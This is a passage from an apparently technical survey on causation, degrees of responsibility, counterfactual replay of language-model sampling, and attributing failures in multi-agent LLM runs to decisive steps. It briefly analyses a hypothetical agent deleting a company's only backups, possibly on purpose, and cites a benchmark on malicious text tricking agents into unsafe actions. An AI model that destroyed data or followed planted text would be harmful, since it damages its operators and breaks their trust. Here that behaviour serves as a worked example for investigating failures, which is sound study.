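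Now suppose E approves at 10:00, the software pays at once, and F approves at 10:01. E's approval released the money, but it fails the test too, because without it F's approval would have released the money a minute later. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates this problem, called *pre-emption*, with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later.

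Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation that handles both cases. It describes a situation by variables and by equations that state how each variable depends on the others. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, simultaneous approvals need only one equation, Paid = E or F. Pre-emption needs two more variables, for which approval released the money:

PaidOnE = E

PaidOnF = F and not PaidOnE

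Paid = PaidOnE or PaidOnF

In Halpern's 2015 version, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome disappears if we hold those variables at their actual values and change the event.
3. No part of the event meets the first two conditions by itself.

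In the pre-emption case, PaidOnF was actually 0. If we hold it at 0 and remove E's approval, nothing releases the money, so E's approval is a cause. If we remove F's approval instead, PaidOnE is still 1 and the payment goes through whatever we hold fixed, so F's approval is not a cause.

When E and F approve the payment simultaneously, it would have been prevented only by removing both approvals. The cause is then the pair, and each approval is "part of a cause". The 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition also let the analyst set other variables to values they did not actually have. If F had not approved, the payment would have depended on E's approval, and the reverse is also true, so those versions count each approval as a cause.

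| Situation | But-for test | 2001 and 2005 versions | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approvals needed | Each is a cause | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| One is enough, both arrive together | Neither is a cause | Each is a cause | The pair is the cause |
| One is enough, E's arrives first | Neither is a cause | Only E's is a cause | Only E's is a cause |

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) builds on the 2015 version because it is the simplest to state and the easiest to generalise. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one, and that at most one can show it is useful.

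The answers depend on which variables the analyst includes. Without PaidOnE and PaidOnF, pre-emption has the same equation as overdetermination, and F's late approval becomes part of the cause. Halpern and Pearl accept this in *Causes and Explanations* and argue that people who disagree about a cause should be debating which model better represents the situation. For payment software, a record of which approval triggered the transfer would usually settle that debate.

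Extra variables can also create causes that seem wrong. Suppose an agent sends a file through server 1 when server 2 would have worked as well, and the model has one variable for "went through server 1" and another for "went through server 2". If we hold the second at its actual value of 0 and switch the agent's choice, the file doesn't arrive, so choosing server 1 counts as a cause of its arrival. Halpern discusses the same problem using a train and two tracks. To avoid it, he excludes imagined situations that are less normal than what happened, such as one where the agent picks server 2 and the file fails to go through it.

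That remedy seems to undermine the answer for pre-emption, which relied on a situation where F approves, E doesn't, and the software still fails to pay. This situation is abnormal too, so the investigator needs a reason to allow it while excluding the other abnormal situation, and the equations don't provide one.

All three versions also give credit for removing a danger that the same act created. In Halpern's example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. With the poison held fixed, the person survives only because of the antidote, so the bodyguard counts as a cause of the survival. Similarly, an engineer might run a risky script only because an agent has backed up the database. If the script destroys the data and the backup restores it, the agent counts as having saved the data. Halpern again appeals to normality.

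### Degrees of responsibility

An approval that needed one other approval to be absent before it mattered seems less important than one that was decisive as things stood. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this with the *degree of responsibility*:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the event. An event that isn't a cause has degree 0. If both approvals are needed, *k* is 0 and each has degree 1. If one is enough and both arrive together, each has degree 1/2. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters has degree 1.

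Those six voters' degrees add up to 6, so the numbers are not shares of a whole. They show how much redundancy a system has. A component with degree 1 for a good outcome is a single point of failure, which is why Chockler and Halpern propose the measure as a test of fault tolerance.

The degree, too, depends on which situations the analyst allows. When E approves first, E's approval has degree 1 if the analyst may hold PaidOnF at 0 while F approves. If the analyst rules that out as unrealistic, F's approval must also be absent, and E's degree falls to 1/2.

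According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility. Carro and Lagnado's bank robbery experiments are a counterexample. If the robbery needed both Brown's order and the AI, each has degree 1, yet participants rated Brown higher. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions, which probably mattered to those participants.

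Their *degree of blame* is the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and each knows that only one rifle has a live bullet and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten. The marksman who fired it has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. An investigator can also calculate blame from what the agent should have known. If agent E put the chance of fraud at 2% and its approval was decisive, its degree of blame is 0.02. If a routine check that it skipped would have raised its estimate to 90%, the investigator may use 0.9 instead.

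### Outcomes that involve chance

Nothing in the payment example was random, so each equation gave a definite answer. A *structural causal model* adds chance by giving each variable a noise term, which represents everything that affects the variable but isn't in the model. For an outcome *Y* and an action *A*, the equation is *Y* = *f*(*A*, *U*), where *U* is the noise. To answer a counterfactual question with Pearl's method, the analyst infers the noise from what happened, changes the action, and recomputes the outcome with the same noise.

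Suppose an agent has to book a flight with an online tool that is sometimes out of service. If its first call fails, the agent can retry a few minutes later or give up.

| Outage (*U*) | Probability | If the agent gives up | If the agent retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | Success | Success |
| Brief | 0.2 | Failure | Success |
| Long | 0.1 | Failure | Failure |

In one run, the agent gave up and the booking failed. The failure rules out the first row, which leaves a brief outage with probability 0.2/0.3 = 2/3 and a long one with probability 1/3. If we change the decision to a retry and keep these probabilities, the booking succeeds if the outage was brief, so giving up was a but-for cause of this failure with probability 2/3. The average effect of retrying is much smaller, 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, because most runs have no outage. If the provider's records show that the outage was brief,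 the 2/3 for this run rises to 1. Without the assumption that a retry never spoils a booking, 2/3 would be only Tian and Pearl's lower bound.

Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, distinguish what *would* have happened in every situation under consideration from what *might* have happened in at least one. If we don't yet know how long the outage lasted, we can say that a retry might have saved the booking, but not that it would have. They built a tool for answering such questions about a decision program. In their example, a simulated self-driving car entered a junction while another car was signalling a right turn, and the other car went straight on and hit it. An investigator starts from the logged situation and changes the signal or allows a range of positions for the other car. The tool then checks every case in that range by logical deduction. This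 shows what the car's program would have decided, but whether a different decision would have prevented the crash also depends on the other driver.

### When data cannot settle the answer

The three steps require a model of how the noise and the action combine, and data about outcomes may not reveal it. Let *A* be the agent's choice of server, 0 or 1, let *Y* be 1 if its request fails, and let *U* be a fair coin. Here are two possible models:

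| Model | Choice | *Y* if *U* = 0 | *Y* if *U* = 1 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Y* = *U* | Server 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| *Y* = *U* | Server 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| *Y* = *A* xor *U* | Server 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| *Y* = *A* xor *U* | Server 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

("*A* xor *U*" is 1 when *A* and *U* differ.) In the first model, half of all requests are faulty and fail on either server. In the second, exactly one server is down at any moment, each of them half of the time. ΔP is zero in both models. But if a request failed, sending it to the other server would have made no difference in the first model and would certainly have saved it in the second. Because a randomised trial of any size would give the same results in both models, statisticians say that the counterfactual is *not identified*.

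An investigator can settle the question only by learning about *U*, for example from records of which server was down. In a simulator, the developer can record every random draw and rerun the episode with a different action, so they don't need to infer the noise. Sakib's event-based schedules suit such reruns well.

Even so, a rerun may include calls that the agent never made originally, and the simulator's code determines their results. If the code makes half of the requests faulty, the rerun will show that the choice of server was irrelevant, but if it takes down one server at a time, the rerun will show that the choice mattered. The rerun gives an exact answer about the simulator, but that answer is right about the live system only if the programmers knew how real faults arise.

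When the noise wasn't recorded, researchers add an assumption. One is *counterfactual stability*, which Michael Oberst and David Sontag introduced in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). Under this assumption, the outcome stays the same unless changing the action makes some other outcome more likely relative to the observed one. Another is *noise monotonicity*, for which the analyst ranks the possible outcomes and assumes that, under any given action, a higher noise value never leads to a lower-ranked outcome.

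Noise monotonicity rules out the second server model, because raising *U* from 0 to 1 turns success into failure on server 0 and failure into success on server 1. The model that Oberst and Sontag use to guarantee stability also implies that the choice of server made no difference, because both servers have the same failure rate. Either approach would mislead an investigator if one server was down. The investigator couldn't detect the mistake from outcome data, because a model that satisfies either assumption can reproduce any set of probabilities. Justifying these assumptions requires knowledge of how the system works.

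### Replaying a language model

Some of the noise in a language model's run comes from its own sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampler picks one at random. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that these probabilities alone don't determine what the model would have written after a different start.

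Suppose an agent's next word is one of three, and a change to the prompt alters their probabilities:

| Word | Original probability | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| ask | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| close | 0.20 | 0.25 |

One kind of sampler lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and draws a random number. If the number is 0.78, it picks "ask" originally (0.50 to 0.80) but "close" after the change (0.75 to 1). A Gumbel-Max sampler instead gives each token *t* its own noise value *U*ₜ, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the largest value of

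log *p*ₜ + *U*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the token's probability. If this sampler picked "ask" originally, it will pick "ask" again with the same noise, because the probability of "ask" grew by a larger factor than that of any other word. The two samplers choose each word equally often overall, yet they give different counterfactuals.

Chatzi and colleagues use the Gumbel-Max sampler and store the state of the random-number generator at every token, so they can replay the noise exactly. They tested this with two small open models and 2,000 prompts, changing one token in each answer and regenerating the rest. The new text resembled the original answer more when they reused the old noise than when they drew new noise.

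Small changes can still have large effects. In one example, a model wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and loses everything. When the name was changed to Maeve and the noise was kept the same, the story began almost identically but ended with the captain reunited with her lost love. Similarly, when an investigator replaces an agent's action in a log, two wordings of the same new action could lead to different outcomes. Averaging over several wordings and fresh samples gives up the exact replay, but the result is less likely to depend on such accidents.

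Most logs presumably don't include the sampler's noise. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to infer it from the text, assuming the sampler was Gumbel-Max. Many noise values could have produced the same text, so the method gives a range of possible counterfactuals.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that tokens are often the wrong level for such questions. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. They ask what it would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. Inferring the noise from the token "2" makes "2" more likely in the lion scene as well, so the agent's cautious choice to hide from the bear counts as evidence that it would have faced the lion.

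In their method, the analyst or another language model first classifies the action as cautious or courageous. The method then infers the noise at that level and finds the matching options in the new scene. In tests on a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments, its counterfactuals kept the meaning of the original action more consistently than token-level ones did. The method predicts what an agent that had shown caution would tend to do. To find what this sampler would have produced with this noise, token-level replay is the correct method, even if the result looks arbitrary.

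### Splitting an effect between agents and environment

A different action can change an outcome directly or by changing what other agents do next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these two effects in a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts or overrides it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

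In one failed run, the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10 and put the patient on mechanical ventilation. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate that treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead. To split this effect, they also calculate what would have happened if the patient had been ventilated at step 10 but the AI and the clinician had later acted as they would have after vasopressors.

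| Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | As they were | 0 |
| Ventilation | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Vasopressors | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.82 |

The step from 0 to 0.374, which is 45.6% of the total effect, comes through later decisions. The remaining 54.4%, from 0.374 to 0.82, comes through the patient's condition.

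These percentages depend on the choice of mixed scenario. Suppose vasopressors work only if the later treatments also change. The mixed scenario above then fails, and the method attributes the whole effect to the patient's condition. We could equally use the opposite mixture, with vasopressors at step 10 and the original later decisions. That also fails, so the method would attribute the whole effect to the later decisions. In both calculations, the parts add up to the total effect, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either one.

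Triantafyllou and colleagues next calculate how much of the effect that runs through later decisions is due to the AI and how much to the clinician. They use the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory that averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. In the example, the AI gets the larger share. They suggest that a clinician who could foresee the effect on the patient, but not how the AI would respond, should bear only 73.5% of the blame for the decision. This implies that 26.5% of the total effect ran through the AI's later recommendations and about 19% through the clinician's own later decisions.

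For a larger test, they generated 600 failed runs and examined every alternative action, keeping the 8,728 that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. When they measured the effects running through the AI and through the clinician separately, the sum could differ from the combined effect by up to 95%. The Shapley shares always add up, by construction. As the clinician overrode the AI less often, the AI's share rose and the clinician's fell, eventually to zero. This is a useful check on the method, although a share of zero would be expected for a clinician who never overrides the AI.

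An agent can be important and still get a share of zero. In a second simulation, a language model told two other agents which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers made one of these agents pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the language model then chose a different destination. The method gave the language model no share of the effect because the model couldn't act on the environment itself. Instead, the method counted the new instruction as part of the delivery agent's behaviour. An investigator who used these shares to assign blame would assign too little to any agent that only gives orders.

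In the delivery simulation, the researchers knew how the noise worked, and their estimates matched the exact values to within the margin of error. For sepsis, they knew only the probabilities, so they assumed noise monotonicity and had to choose a ranking of the patient's possible states. Five other rankings, picked at random, gave similar results on average, so the general pattern seems not to depend much on the ranking, but the 0.82 for one patient still could. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that bounds could replace single figures when the assumption is in doubt, although the parts would then no longer add up exactly to the whole.

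## Finding the decisive step in a failed run

When agents fail at a task, their developer usually starts with the log and wants to know which step to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls this *failure attribution*, which means using the log of a failed run by one or several language-model agents to identify the agent and step responsible. People can do this by hand, but one log often takes them from several minutes to tens of minutes, according to *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026). Most research therefore tries to automate the task, usually with another language model.

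### Decisive steps and inevitable failures

Most benchmarks ask for the *decisive step*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as a formula. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step *i*. The decisive step is then

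*i*\* = min { *i* : *Z*(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 }

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. The two definitions can disagree even about a very short log, such as this invented one:

1. The planner asks the researcher how much compensation a customer is owed.
2. The researcher opens last year's policy and reports €60. The current policy gives €40.
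3. The checker, whose job is to compare amounts with the current policy, approves €60.
4. The clerk pays €60, which nobody can reverse.
5. The clerk emails the customer to confirm.

Correcting step 2, 3 or 4 would have prevented the overpayment, so each is a but-for cause. Step 2 is the decisive step because it is the earliest of the three, but failure became inevitable only at step 4, when the money left the account. Chen and colleagues would blame step 3, because their rule assigns a failure to the component that had the job of catching an error and missed it. That rule depends on the checker's duties as well as on what it caused. The researcher, the checker and the clerk can therefore each be called responsible, depending on the definition.

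The decisive step also depends on what counts as a correction. The run would also have succeeded if the planner had told the researcher to use the current policy, so step 1 would be decisive even though nothing was wrong with it. *ReCast* (2026) requires only a "feasible corrective action", so step 1 could qualify. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) excludes it by considering only incorrect actions.

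Some failed runs have no decisive step. If the clerk had also emailed the wrong customer, correcting either mistake alone would still have left a failure. For such runs, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This requires measuring how badly a run failed, because a pass-or-fail result would be the same after either correction.

### When the continuation is random

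Both definitions assume that each step could have led to only one outcome. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) points out that a valid action may fail by chance, and a rerun can likewise succeed by chance. If correcting a step leads to success seven times out of ten, the formula above doesn't determine whether the step was decisive, and a failure that is 80% likely isn't yet inevitable.

Probabilities solve this problem. Suppose the researcher opens the old policy in a quarter of runs, the checker catches half of the wrong amounts, and the clerk catches a fifth of the rest. The run always succeeds if the clerk pays the right amount. The chance of success after the researcher's mistake is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The chance before it was 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9.

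| Step | Chance of success before | Chance after | Drop | Chance if corrected | Gain from correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Researcher reports €60 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3. Checker approves | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4. Clerk pays | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The drops in the chance of success add up to 0.9, the run's chance at the start. They show how much each step contributed to the failure without requiring a cut-off for "decisive" or "inevitable". If a tool can fail at random between two steps, the analyst also has to measure the chance of success before and after the tool responds. Otherwise, the drop will include the effect of the tool's random failure.

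The last two columns use a different comparison. The drop compares what an agent did with what it usually does, while the gain compares it with a correct action. If the researcher opened the old policy in every run, the chance of success would already be 0.6 before step 2, so the drop there would be zero, but the gain from correcting the step would still be 0.4. A developer looking for an agent's habitual mistakes therefore needs the gain. However, the gain is largest at step 4 because nobody was left to catch the error, so the largest gain may mark the last chance to prevent a failure rather than the step where it began.

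*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) compares the agent's action at one step with what the agent usually does there. It draws a new action for that step from the same random policy, continues the run, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. When steps interact, it uses Shapley values to divide the credit among them. Its evidence so far comes from synthetic examples with known answers.

### Benchmarks and their annotators

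Zhang and colleagues published the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, a system called CaptainAgent had assembled the team of agents automatically. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team. Experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run and settled their disagreements over several rounds.

The logs in Who&When include what the agents wrote but not the prompts and other inputs they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that a developer can't reliably attribute the failure from such a log for at least 21% of the runs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems. It records inputs and tool calls and includes the software needed to rerun each system.

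Chen and colleagues also report how much TraceElephant's annotators agreed before discussing the uncertain cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The annotators had full logs, so missing information is unlikely to explain all their disagreement. Some failures may not have one clear decisive step.

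An AI judge that knew the correct answer to the task and could search the full logs named the right agent in 65.9% of the runs and the right step in 30.3%. When it had the answer but not the agents' inputs or the description of the system, it named the right agent in 54% and the right step in 17%. When it had the full logs but not the answer, the figures were 59.1% and 26.1%.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that one agent may act many times in a run. A judge can therefore pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, which is partly why naming the agent is easier than finding the decisive step.

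### Methods that only read the log

The simplest method is to ask a language model to find the mistake. Zhang and colleagues tried showing it the whole log at once, or one step at a time until it reported the mistake. They also tried a binary search, asking it repeatedly which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists their reported step accuracies as 25.5% on one part of Who&When and 8.8% on the other, which contains the Magentic-One runs. The 8.8% is worse than the 12% from always naming the last step.

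Liao and colleagues compare later methods with these three. No method in their comparison had access to the correct answer to the task, which may be why the early methods score lower here than in the original paper. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
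| Model reads the whole log | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Model reads step by step | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Binary search | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| AgenTracer (trained) | 63.8 | 20.7 | 63.7 | 37.3 |
| CHIEF (dependency graph) | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA (dependency graph) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

On the CaptainAgent runs, all three early methods identified the right step less often than random choice. EMFA, Liao and colleagues' own method, has the best step accuracy in both columns, but it identified the right step in only two more of the 58 Magentic-One runs than CHIEF. Naagarajan and Streif also cite a published step accuracy of 51.6% on the CaptainAgent runs, slightly above EMFA's.

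AgenTracer is a language model trained to find the decisive step. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, its developers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, with reinforcement learning on about 2,500 failed runs in which that step was labelled. ASCon, which Jiang and colleagues developed, is a classifier that writes no explanation. It turns each step into a list of numbers, adjusts these using the steps before and after, and combines each agent's steps into a description of that agent. It then combines this description with the agent's individual steps to estimate the probability that each step, and each agent, was at fault.

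On the TracerTraj benchmark, ASCon identified the right agent in 81.0% of runs and the right step in 63.3%, compared with 62.7% and 22.4% for AgenTracer. A language model given the whole log scored 59.8% and 20.5%. ASCon may not do as well on another company's agents, because a trained classifier can learn where mistakes tend to occur in a particular collection of runs.

Dependency-graph methods try to separate an error from its consequences. EMFA starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and uses a language model to map which earlier steps each step took information from. It follows these links backwards and marks where a mistake arose, where agents passed it on and where they corrected it. In the refund log, it would follow the €60 from the clerk through the checker to the researcher. It also searches for loops in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress. A model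 then judges which of up to four candidate steps, if repaired, would have saved the run. Without the search for loops, step accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

DCFA, the method Wang and colleagues propose, also has a model write a corrected version of the whole run. For each step it considers, DCFA combines the corrected steps up to that point with the original steps after it, and asks a model to predict the outcome. In the refund log, this would pair a researcher who reports €40 with a checker who approves €60. No real run would look like this, because the checker would have received the €40 figure. The model therefore has to predict the result of an inconsistent story, and its prediction may be weak evidence of what a correction would have done.

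### What a label is evidence of

Neither EMFA nor DCFA runs the corrected version, and Liao and colleagues note that the labels in Who&When rest on expert judgement too. High accuracy on this benchmark therefore shows only that a method agrees with experts about what would have happened, and the experts could be wrong.

Naagarajan and Streif looked for the step that made failure inevitable in runs on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. After each change an agent made to the database, they used a program to test whether the correct actions could still lead to the right final state. Of 596 failed runs by an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, only 66 (11.1%) contained a change that made success impossible. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while it could still have completed the task. For these runs, Naagarajan and Streif label the step where the agent gave up as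 decisive by convention, because no earlier step had made failure inevitable.

Counting giving up as the decisive step makes the label easy to guess. In three sets of runs where agents mostly gave up, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Among failures with a verified point of no return, rules based only on position did little better than chance. An AI judge, Mistral-Small-24B, initially named the labelled step in 41% of one set and 5% of another. After it was told that giving up counted as the decisive step, its accuracy rose to 85% and 31%, so much of its apparent error came from using a different definition.

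The share of failures with a verified point of no return also varies widely. It was 36.4% on the airline tasks and 2.3% on the retail tasks for the same Llama agent, and 87.4% for an agent based on GPT-4.1 on the telecom tasks of a later version of the benchmark. Naagarajan and Streif recommend that every benchmark publish this share and that researchers report by how much a method beats the best position-based rule.

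Many runs also contain several mistakes. In TRAIL, a collection of 143 annotated runs, 81.1% have more than one marked error, and the average is about four. Labeling only one step in such a run leaves out the other mistakes, even if correcting one of them would also have helped.

### Running the corrected version

The direct test is to restore the situation before the suspected step, replace the action and let the agent continue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this in a simulated back office where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A diagnosing model read the log of a failed run, chose one step and proposed one replacement action. The simulator restored the exact state before that step and executed the new action, and the original agent then continued five times. For comparison, the agent also continued five times from the same step with its original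 action. Canale and Soulis call the difference *causal repair*:

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

This is the gain from correcting in the earlier table, estimated for one proposed correction. The comparison runs matter because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without help. When Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

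Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failed runs. After the proposed corrections, between 34.5% and 55.8% of continuations succeeded, depending on the model. Causal repair ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7, but no difference between two models was significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. Five of the 62 failures were never repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis say their comparison removes the 27.7% spontaneous recovery from every score, but the figures for individual models imply that it removed only about 2 to 12 points. Agents evidently recovered less often from the steps the models chose than from random ones.

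It can be hard to name a single decisive step. In one run, the agent failed because its last email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Most models rewrote the email at step 43, and nearly all of these rewrites succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the original email. Two models instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none without the lookup. Both corrections seem to have worked, so an annotator could have defended labelling either step. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and success fell from three continuations in five to none.

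Canale and Soulis also tried scoring each model by how often it agreed with a consensus label, the step that the other models chose most often in that run. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra ranked first instead of eighth, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43. Choosing the consensus step did go with better repairs (48.1 points, compared with 30.5 for other steps), so the label contains some information. Because the labels came from models, the result is only indirect evidence about human annotators.

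A failed repair doesn't prove that the model picked the wrong step, since it may have picked the right step and proposed a poor action. The models could also change only one action and couldn't give the agent advice. The 62 runs came from small models, and Canale and Soulis excluded runs in which the agent often recovered on its own when it tried again. For failures due mostly to bad luck, repeating the original action would often succeed, so a correction would help less.

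Chen and colleagues also let a judge rerun a system from the steps it suspected. The judge's step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means it matched the experts' labels in about 7 more of the 220 runs. Because those labels were the standard for scoring, if a rerun correctly showed that a label was wrong, a judge that accepted the result would have been marked wrong.

A restored run can behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random. The restored copies behaved identically to each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 states when 20% did. The saved files had omitted the position of the random-number generator, and including it removed every divergence. The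 final score never changed in this test. Comparing the restored copies only with each other would not have revealed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no published replay method that reports how often its restored runs match the original, although Canale and Soulis verify that every recorded observation recurs before they change anything.

Researchers can also create failures with a known origin by replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting an error. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes the use of this method in Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report 12,326 labels produced this way. Because the run had succeeded without the error, these labels have better causal support than an expert's opinion. However, inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own, so a method that finds inserted errors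 may still miss natural ones.

### Failed runs without successful ones

In most of these benchmarks, the judge sees only failed runs and knows that they failed, which someone watching an agent at work wouldn't know. Canale and Soulis measured the difference this makes by having models watch runs step by step, without knowing how they would end, and replace at most one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair on the 62 failed runs fell from 45.2 points to 30.6. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear change. The models also watched 25 runs that were going to succeed, and intervened unnecessarily in 1 to 8 of them.

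Failed runs alone also can't show whether a type of mistake is associated with failure. If a checker skips its check in 60 of 100 failed runs and in 60 of 100 successful runs, skipping the check isn't associated with failure, but someone who looked only at the failed runs could think it explained them. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, this problem affects MAST, a well-known list of 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems, and MAST's creators found that verification failures were frequent in successful runs too.

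Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar pattern in ActBench, a test of whether malicious text can trick agents into unsafe actions. The text reached the agent through an online service's response in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but that was also the delivery route in 84.6% of the test's labelled tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files and similar sources, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. An analyst who looked only at the successful attacks could not have known that the concentration came from how the benchmark's designers had distributed the tasks.

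## Telling a choice from an accident

If a failed run succeeds after an investigator corrects one of its steps, that step helped cause the failure. This doesn't show whether the agent took the step in order to cause the failure. Suppose a company asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes the largest folder, which holds the only backups. The deletion caused the loss of the backups, but the agent may have been looking for large folders or for backups to destroy, and its actions would be the same in either case.

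An investigator can tell these apart by changing which action leads to the outcome and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes with it. Here, that means restoring the server and moving the backups:

| Where the backups are | Agent that looks for large folders | Agent that aims to destroy backups |
|---|---|---|
| In the largest folder, as before | Deletes the largest folder | Deletes the largest folder |
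| In a small folder | Deletes the largest folder | Deletes the small folder |
| On a server it can't reach | Deletes the largest folder | Has no reason to prefer the largest folder |

The investigator can't tell the two agents apart by repeating the original situation, no matter how many times. Both agents would also have an intention quotient of 1 in that situation, because both make the loss as likely as possible.

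The agent has to be able to notice the change. An agent that aims to destroy backups but doesn't know they have moved will keep deleting the largest folder. The investigator also needs several runs in each situation, since an agent may pick a different folder by chance.

An agent that looks for large folders may still be to blame. It may not have known what the folder held, or it may have known and deleted it anyway. The investigator can tell these cases apart by adding a note to the folder saying that it holds the only backups. If the agent reads the note and still deletes the folder, it accepted the loss as a side effect, and the developer has good reason to change the agent.

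### Moving the reward, the floor and the agent

Déletang and colleagues applied this kind of test to the T-shaped maze described in the first section, where one agent ignored the reward's position. They also changed the floor independently of the reward. The same agent went left with probability 0.996 on a grass floor and right with probability 0.987 on a sand floor. For the agent that followed the reward, these probabilities were 0.515 and 0.497, so the floor made almost no difference. The first agent had collected its rewards as a by-product of following the floor.

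In another maze, the floor at the start of a wide corridor showed which way to turn at the end. Two agents almost always turned correctly, although only one had an internal memory. The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall before it reached the turn. The agent with a memory still turned correctly with probability 0.996, but for the agent without one, the probability fell to 0.107 after one kind of floor and 0.004 after the other. That agent had been walking along the wall on the correct side and using its position to choose the turn.

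Sometimes an analyst has only one run by an unfamiliar agent. In the *gated room* experiment, two identical rooms each contain a red and a green pill, and one of two gates opens at random. The agent goes through the open gate and takes the red pill. The analyst can't tell from this run whether the agent would have taken the red pill if the other gate had opened. It might prefer red, but it might also have chosen at random or gone to the nearer pill.

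Déletang and colleagues obtained a definite answer by assuming that the agent was one of two types, red-loving or green-loving, and that both were equally likely. They trained an agent of each type, and their results imply that each took its preferred colour with probability 0.996. After one red pill, the probability that the agent is red-loving is therefore also 0.996. The probability that it would have taken red behind the other gate is

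0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992

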